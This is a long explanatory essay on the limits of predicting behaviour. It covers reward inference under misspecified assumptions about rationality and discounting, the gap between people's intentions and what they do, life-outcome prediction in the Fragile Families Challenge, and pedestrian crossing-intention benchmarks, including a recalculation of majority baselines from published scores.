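Someone betting on the chess player's next game against her nephew can rely on a record of her past games, without knowing whether she blunders or loses on purpose. Similarly, software that forecasts behaviour in familiar conditions can copy the pattern without estimating a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer predicts her perfectly without knowing what she wants.

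A chess coach needs to know why a player makes a losing move. If she overlooks knights, the coach should point them out, but if she is letting her nephew win, that advice would be useless. The same problem arises with software that sells things. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system may show someone a manipulative advertisement and then conclude from the purchase that she likes the product. Its sales forecast could be accurate even if she regrets buying it.

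Forecasts also become less certain when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that researchers could not learn from past data how people would respond to a lower one. Instead, they estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher fuel tax, would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Copying past behaviour could not have supported those conclusions, but estimating preferences requires assuming that people had been choosing rationally.

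Even complete knowledge of someone's aims may not be enough to predict what they will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for AI systems and gives the example of a system that chooses between two medical treatments. The system knows exactly how each treatment affects the patients it has seen, but it must now treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Two different sets of beliefs about the role of blood pressure fit everything observed so far, yet they favour opposite treatments. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, an observer can establish only that the system expects one treatment to score anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the other. This observer knows the system's aims and knows that it chooses optimally, and is unsure only of its beliefs. An observer predicting a person is usually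 also unsure of the person's aims and of the mistakes they make.

### Which wrong assumptions do the damage

Engineers usually deal with the unknown planner by assuming one. They often use the formula from inverse planning, in which the rationality parameter β sets how reliably people choose the best action. No such formula describes people exactly, so engineers need to know how wrong it can be before the inferred reward function becomes misleading.

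Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed mathematically that a wrong β is harmless when the software has unlimited data. If the engineers set β to 2 and the true value is 1, the software infers scores half as large as the real ones, which leaves the ranking of all possible behaviours unchanged. A wrong β did mislead the household robot, because the engineers had fixed the scores in advance and the software could not rescale them to compensate.

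The formula also tolerates many other mistakes if the software only has to identify the best behaviour, without ranking the alternatives. The person must take each available action at least occasionally, and in each situation she must take the best action more often than any other. A chess player can meet this condition if she occasionally overlooks a knight's attack on her queen, but if she overlooks it in most games, she does not meet it and the software may infer that she wants to lose the queen. Skalse and Abate found no kind of error that a model assuming perfect choice tolerates.

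Errors about how people value the future can be far worse. Most models include a discount rate, a number by which they multiply a reward for each step of delay. Suppose a woman leaving work can go straight home, which scores 0, or go to the gym first. The software infers from how often she chooses the gym that this route is worth 1 point more to her. The engineers have set the discount rate to 0.89, but hers is 0.90. One reward function that fits her choices gives 179 points for going to the gym and −200 for the journey home from there, because 179 − 0.89 × 200 = 1. At her true discount rate, the gym route would score 179 − 0.90 × 200 = −1. Software that advised her using these scores would send her straight home, although she prefers to go to the gym.

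Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward function, contrary to what they presumed in their 2023 paper. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all behaviours identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Almost any two reward functions are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, so in the worst case the inferred function may be no closer to the true one than an unrelated function would be.

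Software can also misread what a person wants if it is wrong about what their actions lead to. Take a grid where the ground may be slippery. On slippery ground, someone who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function might give 1 point for each of these movements. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so behaviour on slippery ground can't distinguish them. On firm ground, where people move as they intend, stepping right earns 1 point under the first function and loses 1 under the second. If the software is wrong about whether the ground is slippery, it may therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants.

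| What the engineers get wrong | Is the best behaviour still identified? | Is the full ranking still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, though the best action is still the most common | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| They assume perfect choice, but the person makes mistakes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The discount rate | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
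| What actions lead to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

These are worst-case results, and a single bad reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. The gym example needed implausible scores of 179 and −200 to explain a preference worth 1 point, and software that favoured smaller scores would probably avoid them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may help, as long as the true one isn't excluded. The problem still matters in practice, because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely and engineers can't just look up the right number. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments in which Chan and colleagues found large errors in inferred rewards when the model of behaviour was wrong, and smaller errors when it was more accurate.

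Checking how well the model fits a person's behaviour may not expose the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a standard model can explain any pattern of behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. If the person doesn't choose as the model assumes, the software can still find a reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly but may not describe what she wants.

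### Where better assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Since behaviour alone cannot justify those judgements, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and engineers could build them into software. For instance, hardly anyone would believe that the chess player is trying to lose and failing, so a program could treat that explanation as extremely unlikely from the start.

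People agree less in harder cases. If a man on a diet orders dessert, some observers will say he wanted it and others that he gave in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice in an experiment was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even how people assess their own values can depend on the order of the questions. Software built on one group's assumptions may therefore misjudge people outside that group. If everyone shares a false assumption, the software will repeat it.

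Another approach is to use tasks in which people's aims are known to learn how they make mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training software on such tasks to infer rewards directly from behaviour. If researchers paid the chess player for each win, for example, they could see how often she still overlooked knights and use that to interpret her other games. This is probably the most practical reply, but it assumes that the money makes her want to win and that she makes the same mistakes when nobody is paying her. Skalse and Abate also note that a 2019 study reported significant practical challenges in learning a model of behaviour separately from the rewards.

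How a person reaches a decision could reveal more about what they want than the decision itself. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent, Bob, is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think he probably has the weaker hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the stronger one. Nobody can yet read a human brain to see which calculation it made. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could find out by reading the code, but only if the names in the code mean what they appear to mean.

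Asking the person is much easier, and Skalse and Abate suggest combining observed behaviour with other sources of data. But speech is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires an assumption about why the person is speaking. If the chess player says she didn't see the knight, she may be admitting a blunder, but she might say the same thing if she had let her nephew win and didn't want him to know. There is much less reason to doubt her if she says it to a coach she is paying to improve her game.

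## How well a known intention predicts what a person does

Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, review the evidence and conclude that people carry out their intentions only about half the time. Psychologists call this shortfall the intention–behaviour gap. Suppose a woman tells a fitness app on Monday that she intends to swim after work on Thursday, and she means it. The app doesn't have to infer her intention, but it could still be wrong to predict that she will swim.

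### How wide the gap is

*The intention-behaviour gap in physical activity* (2023) combines studies of 29,600 people and divides them into four groups by whether they intended to be active and whether they were. The groups' shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the researchers estimated each one separately.

| | Active | Not active |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to be active | 38.7% | 33.0% |
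| Did not intend to be active | 4.2% | 26.0% |

An app that predicted that all these people would do as they intended would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 58% if it always predicted inactivity. The first method has an MCC of 0.37, so intentions do help predict activity, but mostly for people who don't intend to be active. The app would be right about 86% of those people, but only slightly more than half of those who intend to be active.

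Exercise takes repeated effort, so it may be harder to predict than other behaviour. Across 422 studies of many kinds of behaviour, Sheeran and Webb report an average correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and what they later did. For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 among 47,548 people. Intentions therefore account for 28% of the variation in behaviour generally and 17% of the variation in exercise, calculated by squaring the correlations.

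Some of these figures may be too high, because many studies rely on people's own reports of what they did. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites a review in which intentions and people's sense of control together accounted for 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour, but only 20% of the variation in objectively measured behaviour. The lower figure is the closer comparison for an app that checks its forecasts against the pool's entry records.

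A correlation also doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. A woman who swims every Thursday probably intends to swim each time, but she might go out of habit even without that intention. To test whether intentions cause behaviour, researchers need to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too. Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 such experiments in 2006. Each compared people who received a treatment that strengthened an intention with a control group. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

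The statistic d is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.66 means the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group. For behaviour, the figure was about 64%. If the treatments had no effect, it would have been 50%.

The drop from 0.66 to 0.36 fits the correlational results well, although researchers often cite it as evidence that intentions matter less than those results suggest. If intentions and behaviour have a correlation of 0.53, and all of it comes from intentions causing behaviour, then a change of 0.66 in intention should change behaviour by about 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35. The experiments found a change of 0.36. The treatments may have affected behaviour in other ways too, so the match isn't proof, but both kinds of study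 are consistent with intentions having a moderate effect on behaviour.

### What happens between the intention and the act

By Thursday evening the woman may have forgotten. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. She may also remember only after she has left her swimsuit at home. Many intentions depend on preparation, such as packing a swimsuit, and people often neglect it even when they are strongly committed to the main act.

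She may also change her mind. On Monday she was rested and found it hard to imagine how tired she would feel after work on Thursday. Unpleasant feelings can stop people from acting even when they remain committed. Among people who strongly intended to keep a psychotherapy appointment, those who worried about the appointment were more likely to miss it.

Habit is another common reason people don't do what they intend. If a woman plans to swim after work but takes the same train home every evening, leaving the office may be enough to send her towards the station before she has thought about the pool. People may also not notice that they have started pursuing a different goal. In one study, drivers who intended to drive safely were less likely to do so after experimenters subtly prompted the goal of moving fast.

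The app could predict some of these failures with better data. It could check whether the pool is open, and a record of past Thursdays would show how often the woman had gone straight home. But no data available on Monday would show that she will have a headache on Thursday or that a colleague will invite her to dinner.

### Which intentions are more reliable

An intention predicts behaviour much better if it stays the same over time. Across seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 when intentions were stable and 0.27 when they were not. Stable intentions therefore accounted for 36% of the variation in behaviour, compared with 7% for unstable ones. The app could therefore ask the woman again on Wednesday. If her answer has changed since Monday, the app should give little weight to either answer.

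Intentions also predict behaviour better when people feel able to carry them out, though this makes less difference. Conner and Norman cite a pooled analysis of 36 tests in which the coefficient linking intention to behaviour was 0.56 for people with a strong sense of control and 0.42 for people with a weak one. That sense of control may be mistaken, since people often misjudge how difficult something will be. In *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022) found that the link between intending to exercise and doing so was also stronger for people who had few conflicting goals, expected to regret not exercising, or saw exercise as part of who they were.

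Experience can make a person's intention a better or worse predictor of what she does. Someone who has swum a few times has a more realistic and stable intention than someone who never has. But once repetition has made swimming a habit, the app can learn less from her intention about whether she will go, and her record of past visits may be a better guide than anything she says.

A specific plan makes people more likely to act. Psychologists have studied "if-then" plans, such as "If it is Thursday and I am leaving the office, then I will walk to the pool." Such a plan makes the moment easier to notice and the response more automatic. Sheeran and Webb report that across 94 studies, people who made these plans did better than people who had only formed an intention (d = 0.65). If half of the people who only intend to swim go swimming, an effect of that size would raise the share to roughly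 three-quarters. Across a larger set of 642 tests, the effect ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome, and the low end would raise the share only to about 60%. The app could ask the woman for such a plan, though the question might itself change what she does.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The app has to predict only three days ahead. Over several years, many more events can intervene, and even very detailed information about a person may be of little help. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, using a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The test measured how much of a family's future researchers could predict from its past. It was not about intentions, because people don't intend outcomes such as eviction.

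The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. These included data from interviews with parents, teachers and children, tests of the children's abilities, and observations of their homes. Participants also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's grades and "grit", the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Valid predictions came from 160 teams.

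The organisers scored them using R², calculated on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

y is the true outcome for a family, ŷ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome among the families used for training. Σ adds up the squared errors over all the families in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts ȳ for every family scores 0.

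The best models had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 10% smaller than if the team had guessed the average every time. For a score of 0.05, it was 2% or 3% smaller.

Most of the data added little, since a simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. Three of the variables described the mother when the child was born: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The teams used a variety of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same families. Combining the predictions therefore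 did not improve them substantially.

A low R² doesn't always make a prediction useless, especially for rare events. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, so a model that never predicted eviction would be about 94% accurate. A model that correctly identified a quarter of families as having a 15% risk of eviction and the rest as having a 3% risk would have an R² of only about 0.05, yet a charity could use it to decide where to offer help. However, 85% of the higher-risk families would not be evicted, so it would be wrong to treat any one of them as if it were going to be.

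### Error that better data could remove

To find out why the models had failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They focused on grades and deliberately included many children who had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide a model's average squared error into two parts:

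E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is a child's grade, X is all the data about that child, and f(X) is the model's prediction. E means an average, so E(Y | X) is the average grade of all children with the same data. The first part, irreducible error, exists because children with identical data get different grades. The second, learning error, exists because the model has not found the correct average for such children.

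For example, two children might have identical data but grades of 2 and 4. The best possible prediction for both is 3, which gives an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts 2.5 for both has an average squared error of 1.25. The extra 0.25 is learning error, which a better model could remove. Reducing the error below 1 would require data that distinguished the two children.

The interviews suggested several reasons why children with similar data might get different grades. In some cases, the important event happened after the period the data covered. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles usually did well at his online school, but in the term that counted he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a grade average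 of 3.15, but he got 1.75.

In other cases, the information existed earlier but the survey had not recorded it. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school and grandparents who gave her a stable home, and she did better than predicted. Hennessey answered on the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In her interview, she described fights in which her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model could not distinguish her from children whose relationships with their mothers were merely distant.

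Researchers can easily find a cause for bad grades after the fact, and many children who lose a parent stay in school. To reduce the risk of finding a false cause, the researchers had someone who did not know the child's grades lead each interview. But 40 families are too few to show how much of the total error came from each cause.

Asking more questions might not have solved the problem. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because what mattered differed from child to child. Each new question also makes the correct averages harder to learn. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children. More data about each child can therefore reduce irreducible error but increase learning error,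 unless researchers also study many more children.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling the first kind of error irreducible. Better questions could have revealed Lola's neighbour or Hennessey's fights, so the errors in those two cases came from missing information. Yan and Rahal reserve the term for randomness that would remain even with perfect measurement and a perfect model, and they argue that nobody can know how much of it exists. New kinds of data give them some support. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. It warns that the results may not apply to pupils today.

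The disagreement is partly about words, because Lundberg and colleagues say that their irreducible error depends on which data a model has. But they also expect predictions of life outcomes from long-running surveys to stay poor, whereas Yan and Rahal think these outcomes might one day be easy to predict. On present evidence, the more pessimistic view is safer for long periods, since no questionnaire at age nine could have recorded that Charles would move to the basement years later. Both teams agree that predictions are easier over shorter periods, because there is less time for something unexpected to happen.

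### The retest ceiling

Researchers can estimate part of this limit for survey answers by asking people the same questions twice. A model can hardly be expected to match every answer if people don't repeat their own. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) found that American adults who retook a standard social survey after two weeks gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. They used that figure to judge language-model simulations of the same people.

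Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers when asked again, and a model predicts 68% of their answers correctly. The model's accuracy is then 85% of the people's own consistency (68 divided by 80), but it is still wrong on 32% of the answers, and anyone who acts on a single prediction faces that error rate.

The 85% also includes answers the model could have got right by guessing. If always choosing the most common answer to each question is right 55% of the time, doing so would score 69% of people's consistency without using any information about the individual. The model would then have covered 13 of the 25 percentage points between that baseline and people's own consistency, or about half.

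The 80% retest figure is also only a rough ceiling, because a model can sometimes exceed it. If every question had two possible answers and each person gave their usual answer 89% of the time, two sets of answers from the same person would agree about 80% of the time, because a lapse on either occasion would usually produce a mismatch. But a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 89% of the time. If people instead answered 60% of the questions the same way every time and the other 40% at random, they would also repeat 80% of their answers, but no model could do better than 80%. Researchers cannot tell from the retest figure alone which case applies. They cannot calculate even this rough ceiling for a single act, such as the woman's swim on Thursday, because she cannot live through the same evening twice.

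## Predicting what pedestrians and drivers will do

The fitness app had to forecast three days ahead, whereas a driverless car only needs to predict what a pedestrian will do in the next second or two. The shorter period makes prediction easier, but the car has no earlier data on the pedestrian and may have observed her only briefly.

Researchers usually test such forecasts with a standard task. The software receives 16 frames of video, about half a second, from a camera in a car and must predict whether a pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds later. The videos come from JAAD and PIE, the two collections whose intention labels depend on onlookers' opinions, but researchers check the predictions against what the pedestrian did rather than against those labels.

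The JAAD dataset contains 346 short clips from North America and Europe, and researchers use it in two versions. JAAD-beh covers people who cross or seem about to cross. JAAD-all adds 2,100 people who are visible but away from the road and not crossing. The PIE dataset contains six hours of video filmed in Toronto in clear weather.

The task is easier than the one a car faces. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) explains how researchers choose the half-second of video. If a pedestrian crosses, they count back one to two seconds from the frame where she starts. If she doesn't, they count back from the last frame in which she is visible. So for pedestrians who cross, the software only has to make a prediction just before they start. A car has to keep making predictions about everyone it passes, few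 of whom are about to cross.

### What the software uses

Most models use some combination of four inputs. The first is the camera image, which shows the direction the pedestrian is facing and whether there is a crosswalk nearby. The second is her body pose, which may show that she is leaning forward. A separate program extracts the pose from the image as a set of joint positions. The third is her position, marked by a rectangle around her in each frame, and the series of rectangles shows how she is moving. The fourth is the speed of the car carrying the camera.

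Position alone does little to help predict what people already near the road will do. Li and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.48 on JAAD-beh when given only position, no better than guessing, and 0.70 when also given the car's motion, the surroundings and the pedestrian's behaviour. However, human annotators supplied the descriptions of behaviour and surroundings, such as whether the pedestrian was looking at the car. A car would have to work these out itself and would sometimes get them wrong.

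Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*, describe a recent model called ADAPT, which combines all four inputs:

1. For each frame, ADAPT takes a close-up of the pedestrian and a map that labels the parts of the whole scene, such as road and vehicles. It also takes a depth map of each, showing how far away things are. An image network converts all four pictures into grids of numbers.
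2. ADAPT combines the close-up with its depth map, using each to decide which parts of the other to emphasise, and does the same for the scene. It then decides how much weight to give the close-up and the scene in this particular case.
3. A separate network processes the pedestrian's position and pose and the car's speed over the 16 frames.
4. ADAPT now has three summaries of each frame, two based on the pictures and one on the movement. It updates each summary using only the two most relevant of the three, so that unhelpful information doesn't interfere.
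5. A final network combines the 16 frames into a probability of crossing. ADAPT answers "crossing" if the probability is at least 50%.

The restriction in the fourth step seems to help. When Rahman and colleagues let every summary draw on all three, accuracy on JAAD-beh fell from 73% to 70%.

A car's speed can help predict whether a pedestrian will cross in front of it. *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) describes a model that forecasts the pedestrian's position and the car's speed over the next two seconds, then uses both forecasts to predict whether the pedestrian will cross. Without the speed, the model's accuracy on the PIE dataset fell from 92% to 88%. One likely reason is that human drivers slow down when they expect a pedestrian to step out, so the speed partly reflects the driver's prediction. A driverless car has no human driver to provide this information, and its speed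 would depend on the forecast its software is trying to make.

Extra inputs also take time to prepare. Landry and Akhloufi timed an older model that needs body poses and labelled maps of the scene. Each prediction took 193 milliseconds on an ordinary graphics card, nearly all of it spent preparing the inputs. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres in that time. TrajFusionNet, which needs neither input, took 12 milliseconds.

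### Recovering the baseline on JAAD-beh

ADAPT, TrajFusionNet and Li and colleagues' model all score about 74% on JAAD-beh. To judge that figure, a reader needs the majority baseline, which is the score for always guessing the more common outcome and so depends on how many of the pedestrians cross. Papers often leave it out, but readers can calculate it from three scores that papers usually publish: accuracy, recall (R, the share of crossers that the software recognises) and precision (P, the share of its "crossing" answers that are correct).

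Let π be the share of pedestrians who cross. The software misses π(1 − R) of all the pedestrians. It correctly flags πR of them, and because these make up a share P of everyone it flags, its false alarms come to πR(1 − P)/P. The misses and false alarms together must equal the error rate, 1 − acc, so

π = (1 − acc) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P)

In its main results, ADAPT predicts whether a pedestrian will cross with 74% accuracy. It recognises 92% of the people who cross (its recall), and 76% of its "crossing" predictions are correct (its precision). These figures imply that about 70% of the pedestrians in the test crossed. Always answering "crossing" would therefore score 70% for accuracy and 0.82 for F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with ADAPT's 74% and 0.83. ADAPT recognises only about a third of the people who don't cross.

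Because the published scores are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 67% to 74%. Counts of the pedestrians don't settle the matter:

- *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022) counts 402 crossers among 648 people in JAAD-beh, or 62%.
- *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention* (2021) lists 495 who are crossing and 191 who are about to, which makes 72% if the second group counts as not crossing.
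- *High Efficiency Pedestrian Crossing Prediction* (2022) has 1,760 crossing events out of 2,134, or 82%, in the data it used to set its training weights.

None of these is a count of the test videos alone. A better check is to apply the formula to other models tested on the same division of the videos. TrajFusionNet's scores imply that 63% of the test cases are crossers, and Li and colleagues' scores imply 62%. If these estimates are right, always answering "crossing" would score 62% or 63%, with an F1 of about 0.77, and the best models beat it by 11 or 12 points.

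ADAPT's figures don't fit that share. If 62% or 63% of the pedestrians in its test cases crossed, its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of about 77%, so either one of its scores is wrong or its test cases were different. The paper also gives three values for ADAPT's AUC on JAAD-beh, with 0.73 in the abstract, 0.70 in the main results and 0.72 in the comparison with altered versions of the model. The claim that ADAPT is slightly better than its rivals is therefore weak. Small differences between models mean little in any case, because when Li and colleagues ran their own model five times with different random starting points, its accuracy varied by about a percentage point.

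Several older models could barely tell the two groups apart. PCPA, a common comparison model, has an AUC of 0.47, 0.50 or 0.54 on JAAD-beh, depending on the paper. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) had already shown why models need to be compared with a baseline. In one of its tests, programs that always gave the same answer had higher accuracy and F1 than the trained models on both PIE and JAAD.

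### General-purpose models

Some researchers use a general-purpose model that accepts images or video without training it for the task, an approach called zero-shot prediction. *GPT-4V Takes the Wheel* (2023) tested an OpenAI model this way and reported 57% accuracy on JAAD-beh. A later system, OmniPredict, gave GPT-4o still images together with the pedestrian's position and the car's speed, and reached 67%.

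Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Seeing Beyond Frames*, report 73% accuracy for BF-PIP, which gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a short video instead of stills. They instruct the model to act as an autonomous vehicle, consider the pedestrian's movement and posture, the car's motion and the surroundings, and answer in one word. As with the trained models, including the car's speed improved accuracy, from 64% to 73% when the video had a box drawn around the pedestrian. Adding the box's coordinates as numbers lowered accuracy to 68%.

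Judging from BF-PIP's scores, the pedestrian crossed in about 80% of its test cases. Always answering "crossing" would have scored higher than BF-PIP on both accuracy (80% versus 73%) and F1 (0.89 versus 0.80). The share of crossings may be high because the videos were selected differently. Zambare and colleagues used 126 test clips, while the standard test has 117. The table shows each model's mistakes, as inferred from its published scores.

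| Model | Accuracy | Implied share of crossers | Crossers recognised | Non-crossers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 74% | 70% | 92% | 32% |
| TrajFusionNet | 74% | 63% | 93% | 42% |
| Li and colleagues' model | 74% | 62% | 86% | 54% |
| BF-PIP | 73% | 80% | 69% | 89% |

Accuracy alone understates how well BF-PIP performs. Its balanced accuracy is about 79%, compared with 70% for Li and colleagues' model and 62% for ADAPT. But it misses almost a third of the people who are about to cross, which is more dangerous than wrongly predicting that someone will cross. A program that always predicted "crossing" would avoid these misses but make the car brake for everybody near the kerb.

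OmniPredict is harder to assess because its precision and recall imply that 48% of the pedestrians crossed, which doesn't match any of the counts for JAAD-beh. The precision and recall may be averages over both classes, in which case the formula for deriving that share doesn't apply. If the true share is about 62%, OmniPredict is five percentage points more accurate than always predicting that the pedestrian will cross.

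A gain of five points is poor evidence that systems of this kind read pedestrians' minds, as press accounts have said they do. The task measures only whether people cross, not what they are thinking, and it may not always require prediction. In one example from Zambare and colleagues, Gemini's explanation for answering yes is partly that the pedestrian has already walked onto the crosswalk. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores aren't an upper limit, but newer models would need to be compared with the same baseline.

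### Why scores are higher on PIE

Models do much better on PIE, and the baseline doesn't explain the difference. ADAPT scores 92% there, with an AUC of 0.90. TrajFusionNet has results on all three tests, so they can be compared directly. The share of crossers and the balanced accuracy again come from its published scores.

| Test | Implied share of crossers | Best fixed answer | TrajFusionNet's accuracy | Its balanced accuracy |
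|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD-beh | 63% | 63% | 74% | 67% |
| JAAD-all | 17% | 83% | 89% | 86% |
| PIE | 29% | 71% | 92% | 91% |

On PIE, the model beats the best fixed answer by 21 points, so it has learned something about who will cross. PIE provides more information than JAAD, including longer clips and the car's exact speed, where JAAD has only categories such as "moving slow". PIE also includes people near the road who have no intention of crossing, some of whom are presumably easy to recognise. Easy cases can raise scores considerably. TrajFusionNet's balanced accuracy rises from 67% on JAAD-beh to 86% on JAAD-all, which differs mainly in including additional people away from the road.

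The baseline accuracy for JAAD-all is uncertain. *A low complexity contextual stacked ensemble-learning approach for pedestrian intent prediction* (2024) reports that crossers make up only 7% of its test data. At that share, always answering "not crossing" would be 93% accurate, which is higher than ADAPT's 91% on JAAD-all. However, ADAPT's own scores imply that crossers made up about 18% of its test data.

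The share of pedestrians who are about to cross is probably even lower on an ordinary drive, which makes false alarms a serious problem. ADAPT's scores on JAAD-all imply that it recognises 78% of pedestrians who cross and wrongly flags about 6% of those who don't. If 10 of every 1,000 pedestrians a car passes are about to cross, ADAPT would correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 60 others.

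A high score on PIE also shows only that a model can predict people filmed in the same city and with the same equipment as the people in its training data. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) cites *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* as evidence that many models fit one dataset too closely and do badly on another. In their own, milder test, Landry and Akhloufi trained each model on PIE and JAAD-all together, without the car's speed, and then tested it on each dataset.

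TrajFusionNet's accuracy on PIE fell from 92% to 81%. A newer version, TrajFusionNet+, fell from 93% to 88%. Removing the speed accounts for some of this, since that alone had lowered the newer version to 90%. On JAAD-all its accuracy stayed at 89%, but the share of crossers it recognised fell from 82% to 62%. An older model, introduced in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention*, predicted "crossing" for almost everyone on JAAD-all and was 20% accurate.

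Individual mistakes suggest what the models rely on. In one of TrajFusionNet's errors, a pedestrian stands still near a zebra crossing but not in front of it. When the car stops for other people, he crosses from where he is, though the model had predicted that he would stay. In another, the car is turning, which makes someone walking along the roadside appear to move sideways across the picture, and the model wrongly predicts that the person will cross.

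Information about a pedestrian's surroundings can make predictions more or less accurate. The full model in *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* relies heavily on traffic lights and crosswalks. Simpler versions rated a person waiting at a bus stop as likely to cross, but the full model gave a score of 0.89 for not crossing. For someone waiting to cross a street with no light or crosswalk, however, the full model gave a crossing score of only 0.31, while the simpler versions gave 0.65 or more.

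### Forecasting a path

A yes-or-no answer doesn't tell the car where the pedestrian will be. For that, software forecasts her trajectory, a series of future positions. Researchers score the forecast by its distance from her real path:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

Here yₜ is her true position at step t, ŷₜ is her forecast position, and T is the last step. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between yₜ and ŷₜ over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between them at step T.

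A pedestrian at a corner may go straight on or turn, so many programs predict several paths, often 20. Researchers commonly score only the predicted path closest to the one the pedestrian took. This rewards a program for including the right possibility, but a useless forecast can also score very well. Suppose a program has an accurate estimate of a woman's walking speed, 1.4 metres per second, but no information about her direction. It predicts 20 straight paths, evenly spaced around a circle. After 4.8 seconds she has walked 6.7 metres, and the closest of the 20 paths ends only about half a metre from her on average. A path picked at random from the same 20 would end about 8.5 metres away on average. A car must decide whether to brake before it is clear which path is right, so it also needs a probability for each path.

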